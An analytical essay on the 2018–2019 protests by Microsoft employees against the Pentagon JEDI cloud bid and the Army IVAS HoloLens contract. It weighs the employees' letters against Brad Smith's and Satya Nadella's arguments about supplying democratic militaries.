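# Microsoft employees' protests against the JEDI and Army HoloLens contracts, 2018–2019

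## The two military contracts and the course of the dispute

In October 2018 and February 2019, anonymous groups of Microsoft employees published open letters against the company's work for the US military. In the first, they asked Microsoft not to bid for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. In the second, they demanded that it cancel a $479 million Army agreement to adapt HoloLens, its augmented-reality headset, for combat. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Satya Nadella, its chief executive, refused. They said the company would keep supplying the military and that employees who objected could look for other work within it.

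The two contracts had little in common apart from the customer. JEDI was for general computing across the whole Defense Department, and in October 2018 Microsoft was one of several companies hoping to win it. The other contract was for a headset that soldiers would wear in battle, which the Army called the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS). Microsoft already held that contract when its employees wrote to oppose it.

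### JEDI

A cloud customer rents storage and processing power in a supplier's data centres and uses them over a network, instead of running its own machines. The Defense Department was already using cloud services a good deal in 2018, but they were split among separate public and private clouds. The Congressional Research Service's *The DOD's JEDI Cloud Program* puts the number of these clouds at more than 500. JEDI was meant to bring most of that work onto a single cloud.

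The Department of Defense's *Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Statement of Objectives (SOO)* (2018) called for the winning bidder to supply a "general purpose cloud" with two layers: basic computing, storage and networking, and above that the databases and tools the department's people would need to build their own applications. It did not specify the applications. Every part of the department could use the service for both office business and military operations, and in some cases the Coast Guard, the intelligence agencies, allied countries and contractors could use it too.

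The department also wanted the service to be available at every level of secrecy and at the "tactical edge", meaning units in the field, some of them with no network connection. Equipment there had to keep working offline and synchronise later. The supplier would have 30 days from the start of work to provide unclassified services, 180 days for Secret ones and 270 days for the rest, including Top Secret. Artificial intelligence was one capability among many. Officials complained that existing systems could not support large-scale analysis with machine learning for "warfighting needs", and they made such analysis one of the contract's eight main objectives.

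The Pentagon required JEDI to keep parity with the commercial market. New features had to reach military users soon after they went on general sale, at comparable prices. Unclassified work could run in data centres that the supplier shared among all its customers, and only the classified systems had to be physically separate. Much of what the Pentagon wanted to buy was therefore what the winning company's engineers were already building for everyone else, so an individual engineer could have contributed to JEDI through ordinary commercial work.

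The Pentagon issued its final request for proposals on 26 July 2018. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (2020), the contract would go to a single company and be worth at most $10 billion over up to ten years. The Congressional Research Service describes a two-year base period followed by options of three, three and two years, with only $1 million guaranteed to the supplier.

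Most of the public quarrel over JEDI that autumn was about the decision to choose one supplier, not about ethics. Oracle and IBM filed formal protests before any award, and Gizmodo's *Employees Protest Microsoft Bid for Huge Military Contract* lists Microsoft among the companies that had wanted the work split up. Amazon, which already ran a cloud for the CIA, was the favourite.

### IVAS

HoloLens is a headset that overlays computer images on the wearer's view of the room. Microsoft had sold about 50,000 of them by 2018, at around $3,500 each, according to *Built for Speed* (Etemadi and Kamp, 2022), a case study of the Army programme. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Wins $480 Million Army Battlefield Contract* (2018) reported that the US Army and the Israeli military had already used HoloLens in training, and called the plan to use it in live combat a significant step beyond that.

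The Army originally called its project Heads-Up Display 3.0. It briefed interested companies on 7 and 8 August 2018, at an event announced in the Army Contracting Command's *Heads Up Display (HUD) 3.0* (2018), and then invited proposals. In its notice (SAM Daily, 2018), the Army asked for ways to "accelerate lethal defensive and offensive capabilities" and welcomed the use of commercial products. Companies would first submit a short paper. Those the Army selected would give demonstrations, and the apparent winner would then submit a full proposal and negotiate terms.

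The Army wanted much more than a tougher HoloLens. The feature list that Auganix (2018), a trade site, copied from the contract documents includes night vision, three-dimensional sound, a display of the picture from a soldier's weapon sight, automatic or assisted target recognition, and readings of heart rate and possible concussion. Soldiers would train, rehearse and fight with the same device. Fleishman (2018), in *Microsoft Wins $480 Million Augmented Reality Army Contract Amid Employee Protests*, adds some of the performance goals. Ideally, the goggles would detect a human-sized object 150 metres away by starlight with 90% accuracy. Software would suggest routes and warn of tripwires. The kit should weigh no more than four pounds, and preferably little more than two.

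McDaniel (2018), working from the award notice, put the Army HoloLens contract at $479.1 million, which the press rounded to $480 million. Press reports also rounded the number of headsets, often to 2,500. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, gives the exact figure as 2,550 prototypes. The Army planned to develop them in four successive versions, and Microsoft had about two years to do it. The contract came to roughly $188,000 per prototype, more than fifty times the retail price of a HoloLens, so the Army was paying far more for development than for hardware.

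The deal was an "other transaction agreement", a kind of contract that sits outside the ordinary federal purchasing rules. Etemadi and Kamp explain that the price was fixed, so Microsoft would have to pay for any overrun, and that the Army could move on to production with Microsoft alone if the prototypes succeeded. This option is why news reports also mentioned a possible purchase of more than 100,000 headsets, which the Army had not ordered.

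Some accounts of the dispute mistakenly include a much larger sum, $22 billion. Etemadi and Kamp trace it to a separate production deal that the Army signed in March 2021, two years after the employees' second letter. The Congressional Research Service's *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026) instead attributes it to the November 2018 agreement.

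### June 2018 to February 2019

Before the JEDI letter, Microsoft employees had circulated an open letter in June 2018 against the company's cloud contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the US agency that detains and deports immigrants. *Microsoft workers protest use of HoloLens headsets for war* (O'Brien, 2019) places that protest within a year of growing activism across the technology industry. Amazon employees, also in June 2018, objected to their company's sales of facial-recognition software.

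Microsoft's employees looked most to the example of Google. In June 2018, after protests by its own staff, Google declined to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to review drone footage. Soon afterwards it published AI principles that ruled out developing AI for weapons. On 8 October it announced that it would not bid for JEDI.

Google gave more than one reason for withdrawing from the JEDI bidding. Washington Technology's *JEDI bid draws ire of Microsoft employees* reports that the company said it "couldn't be assured" that the work would fit its principles, and that its cloud could not then meet some of the requirements. The second reason probably referred to the certifications needed to hold secret data. The Congressional Research Service adds a third, the choice of a single supplier. Google might have struggled to win anyway, so its withdrawal is weak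 evidence of what employee pressure could achieve by itself.

Four days later, on 12 October, a group calling itself "Employees of Microsoft" published the JEDI letter on the blogging site Medium. The letter did not include the number of signatories, and Microsoft said it could not verify the letter's authenticity.

Bids were due that same day. Gizmodo, citing the trade publication FedScoop, reported that the letter appeared "just hours after" the deadline, and a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the company had submitted its bid on the 12th. If FedScoop was right, Microsoft had already bid when the employees urged it not to, and they could at most have persuaded it to withdraw. The chronology compiled by the DoD Office of Inspector General shows the Pentagon still amending its request on 9 October and receiving seven proposals on the 12th, although the Congressional Research Service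 gives the 9th as the closing date.

Nadella and Smith discussed the subject with staff at the company's monthly question-and-answer session on Thursday 25 October. The next day, Smith set out their position publicly in a blog post, *Technology and the US military* (Microsoft, 2018). He confirmed the JEDI bid and wrote that the company had "readily decided this summer" to pursue the contract, well before the employees published their letter. He also repeated that people who wanted to work on something else could apply for other jobs in the company. The Associated Press (2018) reported that Smith conceded in the post that some workers were still uneasy about the company's military work.

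Smith's post did not mention IVAS or HoloLens, and it named augmented reality only once, among the technologies that raise new ethical questions. The Army's search for a headset had been public since the summer, and the Army signed with Microsoft less than four weeks after the post. The selection process required rounds of papers, demonstrations and negotiation, so Microsoft was almost certainly competing for the contract when Smith wrote, though employees who worked on HoloLens could not have learned this from his post.

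Most accounts date the IVAS award to 28 November 2018, when the Army posted its notice, but the agreement is dated 20 November in the federal procurement records that Etemadi and Kamp consulted. Microsoft said at the time that the agreement extended its long relationship with the Defense Department into a "new area".

The second letter came nearly three months later, on Friday 22 February 2019. A group signing itself "Microsoft Workers" addressed it to Nadella and Smith and circulated it on an internal message board. Its demands went beyond the one contract to weapons work in general. The timing was awkward for the company because Nadella was due to unveil a new HoloLens in Barcelona that Sunday.

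Smith's post came before the award, so he cannot have been answering the objections to IVAS. The employees were responding to him in their letter, which Axios' *Microsoft workers again upset about US military work* (2019) reproduces in full. They explained why they thought his offer of other work was inadequate, and quoted it as a promise that employees "would be allowed to move to other work within the company". Those words are not in the post, where Smith wrote more loosely of supporting "talent mobility", so the employees may have taken them from the staff meeting or from press coverage.

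Microsoft replied to the complaint about the combat headset within the day, saying it remained committed to supplying the Army under the contract. It also referred reporters to Smith's October post, as O'Brien notes. Smith, the company's president, had written the post before Microsoft had the contract.

Nadella himself responded on 25 February in an interview with CNN Business (2019) at the Barcelona trade show. He said Microsoft would not withhold technology from the institutions of elected governments, but that he would keep talking to employees about it.

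The organisers reported growing support for the letter. A representative of the group told Axios on the Friday that more than 50 employees were behind it. The organisers told CNN Business by the end of the weekend that the number was more than 100, and they claimed more than 250 by the day Nadella spoke, according to an update to Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella responds to Army HoloLens contract backlash*. Outsiders could not easily check these counts because the signatories were anonymous to the public.

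## The employees' case against the contracts

Both groups of employees argued that engineers share responsibility for what customers do with their work, and so are entitled to know what the work is for and to refuse to do it. With JEDI, they could not tell what they would be helping the military do. The Army headset's purpose was plain, but the people who had built HoloLens learned of it only after they had done much of the work.

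### The JEDI letter

Microsoft could not verify the JEDI letter, but Medium confirmed to The Hill that Microsoft employees wrote it (*Microsoft employees urge company not to pursue $10 billion Pentagon contract*).

The employees' main evidence about JEDI's purpose was a remark by John Gibson, the Pentagon's chief management officer, who told companies in March 2018 that the programme was "truly about increasing the lethality of our department". The letter's quotation, as CRN's *Employees To Microsoft* reports it, leaves out the end of the sentence. AFCEA's *DOD Pursues Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure* includes the missing words, in which Gibson also promised "the best resources to our men and women in uniform". They don't change the meaning much. The employees could have quoted a blunter remark from the same event, where Brigadier General David Krumm told the companies that JEDI was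 "not an IT contract" but a matter of making sure American troops win.

Still, Gibson's remark is better evidence of what the Pentagon hoped for than of what engineers would build. In comments published by the U.S. Department of Defense, Gibson said that increasing lethality was Defense Secretary James Mattis's first priority. Officials therefore had a reason to describe almost any large programme as increasing lethality, including one that would handle a lot of office work.

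The employees also complained that JEDI was "shrouded in secrecy", which made it nearly impossible to know what they would be building. Taken literally, this is one of their weaker points, because the Pentagon had released a draft of its request in March and discussed it with many companies. The complaint is much stronger as an objection to how general the contract was. The Pentagon had not specified the applications, so an engineer could have read the whole contract without learning what the software would be used for. Gizmodo suggested uses ranging from faster file transfers to automated analysis of surveillance images and mass translation of intercepted documents. The employees asked how workers would know whether they were aiding "profiling, surveillance, or killing", and most of them would never have known for the classified parts of JEDI.

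Engineers cannot see what a bank does with its cloud service either, and few would refuse to serve banks for that reason. The employees also had to show that the unseen uses were likely to be lethal, and they cited Gibson's remark as support. They added that they had joined Microsoft expecting to work on "empowering every person on the planet to achieve more", their version of the company's mission, and not with the intent of "ending lives".

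The obvious objection was that another company would do the work if Microsoft did not. The employees answered that they would ask that company's workers to refuse too, and added, "A race to the bottom is not an ethical position." This is sound enough as a moral claim, because someone who takes part in a harm is not excused by the fact that someone else would have done it, even if refusing changes nothing. But the employees also hoped that refusing would change something, and their case for this was weaker. They pointed to workers at Google, Salesforce and Amazon who had already taken action, and invited others to follow. The Pentagon needed only one willing supplier, though, and Amazon, the favourite, was still in the competition. If Microsoft had withdrawn, Amazon would most likely have won more easily.

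### The HoloLens letter

The employees who wrote in February 2019 made a narrower objection. They acknowledged that Microsoft had licensed technology to the military before and did not ask it to stop. In the full text of their letter, printed in BuzzFeed News' *Microsoft Employees Are Demanding The Company Cancel Its HoloLens Contract*, they wrote that the company had "never crossed the line into weapons development" until IVAS.

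Licensing a product to the military and developing one for it differ in who decides what the product is for. A military licensee gets roughly what every other customer gets and works out its own uses, while under a development contract the company's engineers build to the military's requirements. IVAS began close to licensing and moved steadily towards development. According to DOT&E, the prototypes that soldiers tried in March 2019 were ordinary HoloLens 2 headsets with a thermal sensor and Army map software added. The third version was to be a rugged military device, and the fourth was to be ready for production and provide "enhanced squad lethality".

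Soldiers' reactions shaped the design. Breaking Defense (2019) reported, for example, that the developers cut the range at which the headset could identify a target from 900 metres to 300 in exchange for doubling its field of view to 80 degrees. Soldiers preferred this because they could still see 900 metres through their weapon sights. Janes reported that at a demonstration that November, Microsoft employees controlled the headset's settings while senior Army leaders wore it through mock combat missions.

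The spending supports the same conclusion. A table in the case study by Etemadi and Kamp lists about $537 million in Army funding of Microsoft for fiscal years 2019 to 2021. About $327 million of it, or 61%, went to programming, and less than $3 million went to the category for software products. The figures may include some work other than IVAS, because the same table lists $136 million for fiscal 2018, which ended before the Army chose Microsoft. Even so, the Army was mainly paying for engineers' time, so the employees were right that Microsoft was doing development work rather than just licensing software.

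The employees' second complaint was that many engineers had worked on HoloLens before the contract existed, believing it would help people design buildings and cars, learn surgery or the piano, play games and explore Mars. That belief was reasonable, since Microsoft had generally described HoloLens as a tool for professionals such as architects and engineers, or as entertainment (Fin24, 2019). NASA had also used it to visualise its Mars rovers, according to UploadVR's *U.S. Army Chooses Microsoft's HoloLens For $480 Million Contract*. The employees said these engineers had "lost their ability to make decisions about what they work on" and were now "implicated as war profiteers".

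The employees' complaint is about consent. An engineer can decline a project before starting it but cannot take back code that is already in the product, which is also why the employees thought Microsoft's transfer offer fell short. A sceptic could answer that anyone who builds a general tool knows that strangers will find uses for it. Some military use was already public, but the Israeli military's examples, as reported by CNN, were commanders visualising a battlefield and field medics consulting doctors, which are quite different from a soldier aiming a rifle.

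The employees also argued that IVAS "works by turning warfare into a simulated 'video game,'" and so further distances soldiers from the reality of bloodshed. Using the headset did resemble playing a game, at least in training. In the March 2019 trial, according to DOT&E, soldiers cleared six rooms of virtual enemies, then received a tally of shots taken, kills and shots received, and replayed the action as avatars. After another shooting exercise, the headset displayed the shooter's score. Popular Science's *These augmented-reality goggles let soldiers see through vehicle walls* also likens some of the displays meant for field use, such as markers showing squadmates' locations, to those in video games.

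The letter's least supported argument is that the headset makes killing feel less real. The employees offered no evidence for this, and it is a question for psychologists. A soldier wearing IVAS goggles is on the same street as the target, looking through a transparent display, and can be shot, whereas a drone operator may be thousands of miles away. Any distancing effect would have to come from the display itself or from habits that soldiers pick up in simulated fights. The Army wanted those simulations so that soldiers could fight "25 bloodless battles before the first battle", a phrase quoted by Silicon Republic.

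### AETHER and the three demands

Microsoft already had an internal committee on AI ethics, AETHER, to review such questions. Brad Smith and the researcher Eric Horvitz founded it in 2016, according to Horvitz's website. Axios' *Microsoft out-savvies Google on AI ethics* (2019) reported that more than 100 employees belonged to it and that Smith was one of its two executive-level leaders.

The employees protesting JEDI wanted AETHER to review the cloud products on offer, Packt Hub reports, but their letter also called it an "opaque ethics body". They seem to have objected to its secrecy rather than its existence. The HoloLens letter went further, calling AETHER "clearly not robust enough to prevent weapons development" and citing IVAS as proof.

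There is some evidence that AETHER was not powerless. In April 2018 Horvitz told a conference that the committee "has teeth" and that Microsoft had cut off some customers over possible misuse of AI (Boyle, 2018, *Microsoft is cutting off some sales over AI ethics*). But employees who could not see the committee's deliberations had to take this on trust, so it does little to answer the complaint about opacity.

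The IVAS contract is weak evidence that the AETHER committee had failed. The employees did not say whether AETHER had reviewed the contract, and they may not have known. Microsoft's published principles required AI to be fair, reliable and safe, private and secure, inclusive, transparent and accountable. These are standards for how a system should work, and none of them forbids building weapons. AETHER could have applied them all conscientiously to a combat headset and still approved it.

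The JEDI authors had evidently noticed this gap, because they asked for principles modelled on Google's, as Washington Technology reported, and Google's did exclude weapons. By February the HoloLens authors had turned the idea into three demands:

1. Microsoft should cancel the IVAS contract.
2. It should stop developing "any and all weapons technologies" and publish an acceptable use policy, a rule stating what customers may and may not do with its technology, to make that commitment clear.
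3. It should appoint an independent, external ethics review board with the power to enforce the policy and to confirm publicly that the company was complying.

The second and third demands depended on each other, because the policy would set the limit and the board would check that the company kept to it. Without the board, executives would have interpreted their own rule, and one of them, Smith, was helping to lead AETHER while defending the military contracts. A board without a policy would have had no rule against weapons to apply, as was already the case with AETHER. Cancelling IVAS alone would have left open whether Microsoft could take the next such contract. The policy would also have met the complaint about consent, at least for future work, because engineers could have read it before they joined a project.

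The employees wanted Microsoft to treat ethics as it treated accessibility and security, where its guidelines already went "above and beyond" because the company cared about its customers. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the proposed policy would have determined whom Microsoft could build products for, not just how it built them. It would also have let outsiders block a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

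The employees also never defined weapons technology, so whoever drafted the policy would have had to decide whether it covered JEDI. If the term covered only devices like IVAS, Microsoft could have accepted the policy and still run JEDI. But the same employees began by refusing to create "technology for warfare and oppression", and that wording would probably have ruled out JEDI too.

### Whether IVAS was a weapon

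IVAS did not fire anything, so whether it was a weapon depends on how broadly the word is defined. The Army's own documents are the best source on that question.

The Army wrote in the objectives it sent to bidders, which UploadVR published, that "soldier lethality will be vastly improved" and that squads would be "first to detect, decide, and engage". CNN found that the capabilities in the procurement documents included targeting and threat recognition.

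The headset's most weapon-like function was its link to the rifle. According to the U.S. Army's budget document *Night Vision Systems Advanced Development* (2019), the Army planned to send the picture from a thermal sight on the soldier's weapon wirelessly to the headset, which would line it up with the soldier's own view. The soldier could then see where the weapon was pointing without putting an eye to the sight, and aim faster. The Army's intentions changed little over the life of the programme. DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, written after the Army had given up on the headset, still describes the headset's purpose as helping soldiers to "detect, identify, and engage the enemy with direct fires".

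Microsoft described the same device in milder terms. When the Army announced the award, a company spokesman told Bloomberg that the device would give troops "more and better information to make decisions". Much of what the headset did fit that description. Soldiers used the prototypes to navigate with digital maps and to rehearse, and at the November 2019 demonstration the headset also translated foreign characters.

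Smith gave the most sympathetic example two years after the letter, in testimony to the US Senate titled *Strengthening the Role of Digital Technology in Defending the Nation* (Smith, 2021). Soldiers preparing to free hostages from a building would plan the raid on a digital copy of the building and practise it in a physical mock-up. During the rescue, the headset would show them the layout, thermal images, the hostages' faces and the positions of friendly forces. In this example the technology helps soldiers avoid shooting the wrong people, a real benefit that the employees ignored. But the example is still an armed raid, and Smith left out the weapon sight, which the soldiers would presumably use on the hostage-takers.

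The employees' phrase "weapons technology" is a fair name for the targeting functions of IVAS, the Army's HoloLens headset. Those functions are comparable to a telescopic sight, which cannot hurt anyone by itself, though designing one for an army's rifles would be hard to describe as information services. IVAS was also a map, a radio terminal and a training simulator, so the employees' statement that the Army's use of HoloLens was "designed to help people kill" is accurate about the targeting functions but one-sided about the whole. In 2019 lethality was still only an aim. DOT&E recommended that the Army measure it by comparing platoons with and without the headset, which the Army had not yet done.

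The objection to IVAS is more direct than the objection to JEDI because fewer steps separate an engineer's work from the firing of a weapon. An engineer who improved the headset's display of a weapon sight would know who was going to use it and what for, whereas improvements to JEDI's storage would serve payroll clerks as well as drone analysts, probably using code that Microsoft was also selling to supermarkets. But a cloud that served every part of the US military might eventually contribute to more deaths than 2,550 prototype headsets, so someone who cared only about total harm could reasonably have worried more about JEDI.

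### The signatures

There is no signature count for the JEDI letter, so only the HoloLens letter's support can be compared with the size of the company. The HoloLens letter had more than 50 signatures on Friday 22 February 2019, and its organisers claimed more than 250 on Monday. Fin24 put the total above 100 by late Friday, and Silicon Republic cited a TechCrunch report of more than 200. Two of those four days were a weekend, so the totals do not show what the final count would have been.

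Microsoft had about 131,000 employees according to The Register's *Microsoft 'welcomes dialog' over HoloLens use by the military* (2019), and other estimates went up to about 135,000. The 250 signatures were roughly 0.19% of the staff on either figure. The Register compared this with the 3,000 people who had signed the letter at Google. An earlier petition by Microsoft employees against the company's immigration contract had drawn hundreds of signatures.

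The 0.19% measures how many employees signed the letter, not how many agreed with it. The signers were self-selected, and signing meant putting their names to a demand that their chief executive cancel a contract worth nearly half a billion dollars. Some who agreed will have kept quiet for that reason. When employees of GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, wrote a similar letter about immigration enforcement in October 2019, they asked Fortune (2019) not to name them because they feared retaliation. Other Microsoft employees will have disagreed with the HoloLens letter, not cared, or never seen it, and a petition doesn't record how many. If the organisers counted honestly, at least 250 people objected strongly enough to sign. Microsoft would have needed a confidential survey of a random sample to learn what the other 99.8% thought.

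Gizmodo Australia pointed out that it is not known how many of the signatories, if any, had worked on HoloLens. The complaint about repurposed work applies most to the engineers who did, and the letter refers to them in the third person.

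## The case made by Brad Smith and Satya Nadella

Smith and Nadella argued that elected governments decide how a democracy's military uses technology, and that a company does more good by supplying the military and pressing for better rules than by refusing to sell. Smith made most of this argument in October 2018, and Nadella put it more bluntly in February 2019.

### Smith's post of October 2018

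Smith began his post for Microsoft by arguing that everyone who lives in the United States depends on its defence, so the people who defend it should have "the nation's best technology, including from Microsoft". The company had prospered in the US for 43 years and had worked with the Defense Department for about 40 of them. Its products were already on bases, ships and aircraft, and Smith presented JEDI as a continuation of this work.

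Smith anticipated the objection that the US military does not always fight for good causes. He wrote that "no institution is perfect or has an unblemished track record," and said this had been true of the military. He defended its record by citing the Civil War, which helped to free enslaved African Americans, the liberation of Western Europe in the Second World War, and relief work after hurricanes and earthquakes. The admission is to his credit, given that Microsoft was bidding for a $10 billion contract, but he did not name any blemishes. He chose wars that nearly all his readers would approve of and left out Vietnam and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An engineer deciding whether to equip soldiers for the next war would want to know whether it was likely to resemble the wars he cited or the ones he left out.

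Smith agreed with the employees on much about AI. He wrote that AI and augmented reality raise "new and profoundly important issues", including autonomous weapons, and that no military "wants to wake up to discover that machines have started a war". But he thought the armed forces were used to such questions. People have debated just wars since Cicero, and since the mid-1800s the US has had to deal with a series of new weapons: chemical, biological, nuclear and most recently cyber. He wrote that laws on the use of weapons had repeatedly proved vital to the whole world.

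History supports Smith's view that law can restrain weapons, but the law has often come late. The Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, dates from 1925, after armies had used gas for much of the First World War, and the US did not ratify it until 1975. Engineers may finish a weapon long before anyone agrees on rules for it. To address this, Smith wanted Microsoft to lobby early, and he promised that it would be proactive.

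Smith was clear that Microsoft would lobby the civilian authorities who control the US military, which he listed as the executive branch, Congress and the courts. This makes his case more than an appeal to patriotism. On this view, if Microsoft thinks some military use of AI is dangerous, it should persuade those authorities to forbid it, and meanwhile keep supplying the forces they command. Microsoft had some record of opposing the government while selling to it. Versano and Heath (2018), who interviewed Smith in Lisbon that November, reported that the company had sued several times over surveillance and immigration.

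Smith's last argument was that a company that withdraws loses its voice. He told his interviewers in Lisbon, "We think we'll be more persuasive if we're engaged than if we withdraw." This is plausible, since a supplier learns what its customer is planning and officials have a reason to listen to their suppliers. But Smith treated leaving a market as nearly the same thing as leaving a debate. A company that declines to build a combat headset can still testify to Congress or publish research on autonomous weapons, and the Red Cross has shaped the law of war for more than a century without selling anything to an army. A supplier also has a motive to keep its customer happy, which may make it less willing to criticize. In the post itself, Smith claimed only that withdrawing would "reduce our opportunity" to take part in the debate, which is easier to defend.

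### "All the technology we create"

Smith went further on 1 December 2018, three days after the Army announced the IVAS award. On a panel at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California, he promised the military "all the technology we create. Full stop," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft will give the U.S. military access to 'all the technology'* (2018).

In October, Smith had promised the US military "the best technology that we create", in a post that spent several paragraphs on ethics. His December promise, a remark on a panel and not a written policy, had no exceptions. Taken literally, it meant that Microsoft would never withhold a product from the military, however worrying the use, and could only argue about the use after the sale. Smith did add that the company would "engage to address the ethical issues", but an Army officer in the audience could fairly have taken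 the remark as a commitment.

Smith said at the same event that he wanted people in the technology industry to appreciate the military's "ethical and honorable" tradition. He also described an email from an employee who had grown up in Belgrade, which NATO bombed in 1999. The employee needed time to think through Microsoft's reasons for taking military contracts, and Smith said he understood the hesitation. The employee's history shows a gap in Smith's case, because civilian control lets Americans hold their military to account at elections but gave the people of Belgrade no vote.

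How much the military needed any one company is a separate question. That October, Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chief executive, had said that "this country is going to be in trouble" if big technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department, according to CRN's *Microsoft President On U.S. Military Contracts*. He may have been right about all of them refusing at once, since few companies could have run JEDI, but there was no sign of that happening. Michael Brown, who ran a Pentagon unit that pays commercial companies to build prototypes, said at the Reagan forum that more companies were responding to the unit, despite the protests at Google.

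### Nadella's two claims

In a February 2019 interview with CNN, Nadella said that a company should not "withhold technology" from the institutions that voters in a democracy elect to protect their freedoms. He also said that the decision was not a matter of "arbitrary action by a single company", or of "50 people or 100 people or even 100,000 people in a company".

Nadella's claim about duty was broader than Smith's. Smith had committed Microsoft to the US military and said only that it would work through the issues in other countries thoughtfully, whereas Nadella's words cover the institutions of every elected government. Smith gave the duty a more national basis in a May 2019 NPR interview, *Microsoft President Brad Smith Discusses The Ethics Of Artificial Intelligence*, when he answered a question about the HoloLens letter by speaking of "a patriotic responsibility".

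Nadella's claim about who may decide is the better argument, because it does not depend on gratitude or patriotism. A handful of companies control technology that armies want. If the staff of one of them could choose which of an elected government's defence policies went ahead, unelected people would hold a veto over the voters, however many employees signed the letter. The hundred thousand people Nadella mentioned would have been about three-quarters of Microsoft's workforce. In his view, even a majority that large had no right to decide for the country, and employees who opposed a war could vote and campaign against it like anyone else.

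Two years later, Smith did appeal to employee opinion. He told the Senate that when Microsoft explained to employees its military work and ethical commitments, they "almost uniformly" did not object: "They applaud. Literally." Applause at a company event is poor evidence of what employees think, and if Nadella was right, their opinion should not have mattered.

Others revived the argument from democratic authority in early 2026, when the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, said such decisions should be "in the hands of the people". *Anthropic and the DoW* quotes a statement by Jeremy Lewin, an under secretary of state, who objected that "no private company can dictate normative terms of use" for technology deeply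 embedded in the military. Lewin's version of the argument is strongest where troops already rely on a product, because a company that can restrict it then has power over them. No soldier relied on IVAS in February 2019, when the Army was about to try out the first prototypes. If Microsoft had cancelled, the Army would have lost time and money but no working equipment.

Nadella's argument is also too weak to support his conclusion. Elected officials decide which wars the Army fights and what it buys, but Smith and Nadella decided what Microsoft would offer for sale, and did so "readily" by Smith's account. If employees can't make such a choice because they are few and unelected, neither can two executives, since bidding for a contract is as much a private decision as declining to bid. The executives did have the authority to run the company, which the employees lacked. Citing that authority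 would have been a sound answer to the HoloLens letter, but it comes from company law and has nothing to do with democracy.

### The reply on Opinio Juris

The day after the interview, the international law blog Opinio Juris published the essay *Microsoft's Moral Abdication*. The essay objected first to the word "withhold", arguing that Microsoft was developing new technology to increase soldiers' lethality, rather than being asked by the Army for something it had already made. The author suspected that Nadella knew the difference.

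In 2021 Smith told the Senate that the government should buy commercial technology where it was good enough, and otherwise adapt it, "including through additional product development of the sort illustrated by the IVAS". Designing something new on request is much more to ask of a company than selling what it already has. A company that sells to everyone would need a good reason to refuse the Army an existing product, but it has no duty to develop a new one. The word "withhold" therefore fits JEDI much better than IVAS, since most of what the Pentagon wanted from JEDI was Microsoft's ordinary commercial cloud.

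The essay's main objection is that a maker must weigh how a weapon may be used even when the buyer is a democracy, because "even great democracies do terrible things." It gives two examples. The chemist Louis Fieser developed napalm for flamethrowers, but the US military soon used it to bomb whole areas of Japanese cities, and by the essay's account it killed more people in Japan than the atomic bomb did. Robert Oppenheimer told doubting colleagues on the Manhattan Project that how to use the bomb was a matter for statesmen and generals, and later spoke of having blood on his hands.

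These are extreme cases, and the author says that IVAS is not comparable to the atomic bomb. These cases also don't show that the world would have been better off if the scientists had refused, which would be very hard to prove for a weapon developed during a war against Nazi Germany. But the author demanded only that Microsoft think about the consequences, not that it refuse, and conceded that it might then reasonably go ahead. IVAS might help soldiers tell civilians from combatants, and so reduce unnecessary suffering.

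That concession is a better defence of the headset than anything Nadella told CNN, because it concerns what IVAS would do rather than who was buying it. The essay is less fair when it suggests that Microsoft had not reflected at all, since Smith had clearly thought about AI and war in general. But neither Smith in his post nor Nadella in his reported remarks considered the likely effects of IVAS on civilians or anyone else.

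### When Microsoft refused

Microsoft did withhold technology from democratic institutions when it disliked how they would use it. In the NPR interview where he defended the Army contract, Smith said the company had turned down a California law enforcement agency that wanted facial recognition in all its police cars. Officers would have checked everyone they stopped against a database, and Smith expected them to detain innocent people because the software would make biased and mistaken matches. Microsoft had agreed to supply a prison, however, because the smaller number of faces made errors less likely. Smith said the company had to look at the technology and at "how it's going to be used", which is what the Opinio Juris essay asked it to do.

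Microsoft's refusals later became broader. Vanian (2020) reported in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police* that Smith said in June 2020 that the company would not sell facial recognition to any US police department "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights". Five years later, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after finding evidence that supported parts of a newspaper report about mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians. Smith (2025) wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, "Like every company, we decide what products and services to offer." American police answer to elected officials and Israel has an elected government, so Microsoft was not following the principle Nadella had stated.

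Smith, if not Nadella, has a defense against the charge of inconsistency. A great deal of law governs the US military, while no national law governed police use of facial recognition, and a company that waits for such a law before selling to police is deferring to the legislature. But Smith had said in Lisbon that autonomous weapons and other uses of AI badly needed federal regulation too, and he did not hold back military sales until it was passed.

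Microsoft's position in 2026 was closer to Smith's post than to his "full stop". In a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, Microsoft (2026) repeated almost word for word that the people who defend the country should have its best technology. It then said that AI should not be used for mass surveillance at home or to "start a war without human control". In 2018 Smith had mentioned wars started by machines as something that militaries feared, and now the company presented human control as a condition on the use of AI. Microsoft also had a financial interest in Anthropic. GeekWire reports that it had agreed to invest up to $5 billion in the company, which was to spend at least $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. But a brief that discussed only the cost to contractors would also have served that interest, so the limits probably reflect more than business.

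Smith's more modest argument is sound. A company can reasonably choose to arm an elected government, leave decisions about war to that government, and lobby for stricter rules. Nadella was also right that Microsoft's employees had no mandate to set defence policy. But neither point obliges a company to sell. Tech Policy Press wrote during the Anthropic dispute that in a market economy the military decides what to buy and companies decide what they are willing to sell. Google, for example, declined to bid for JEDI, and the Pentagon continued with the other bidders.

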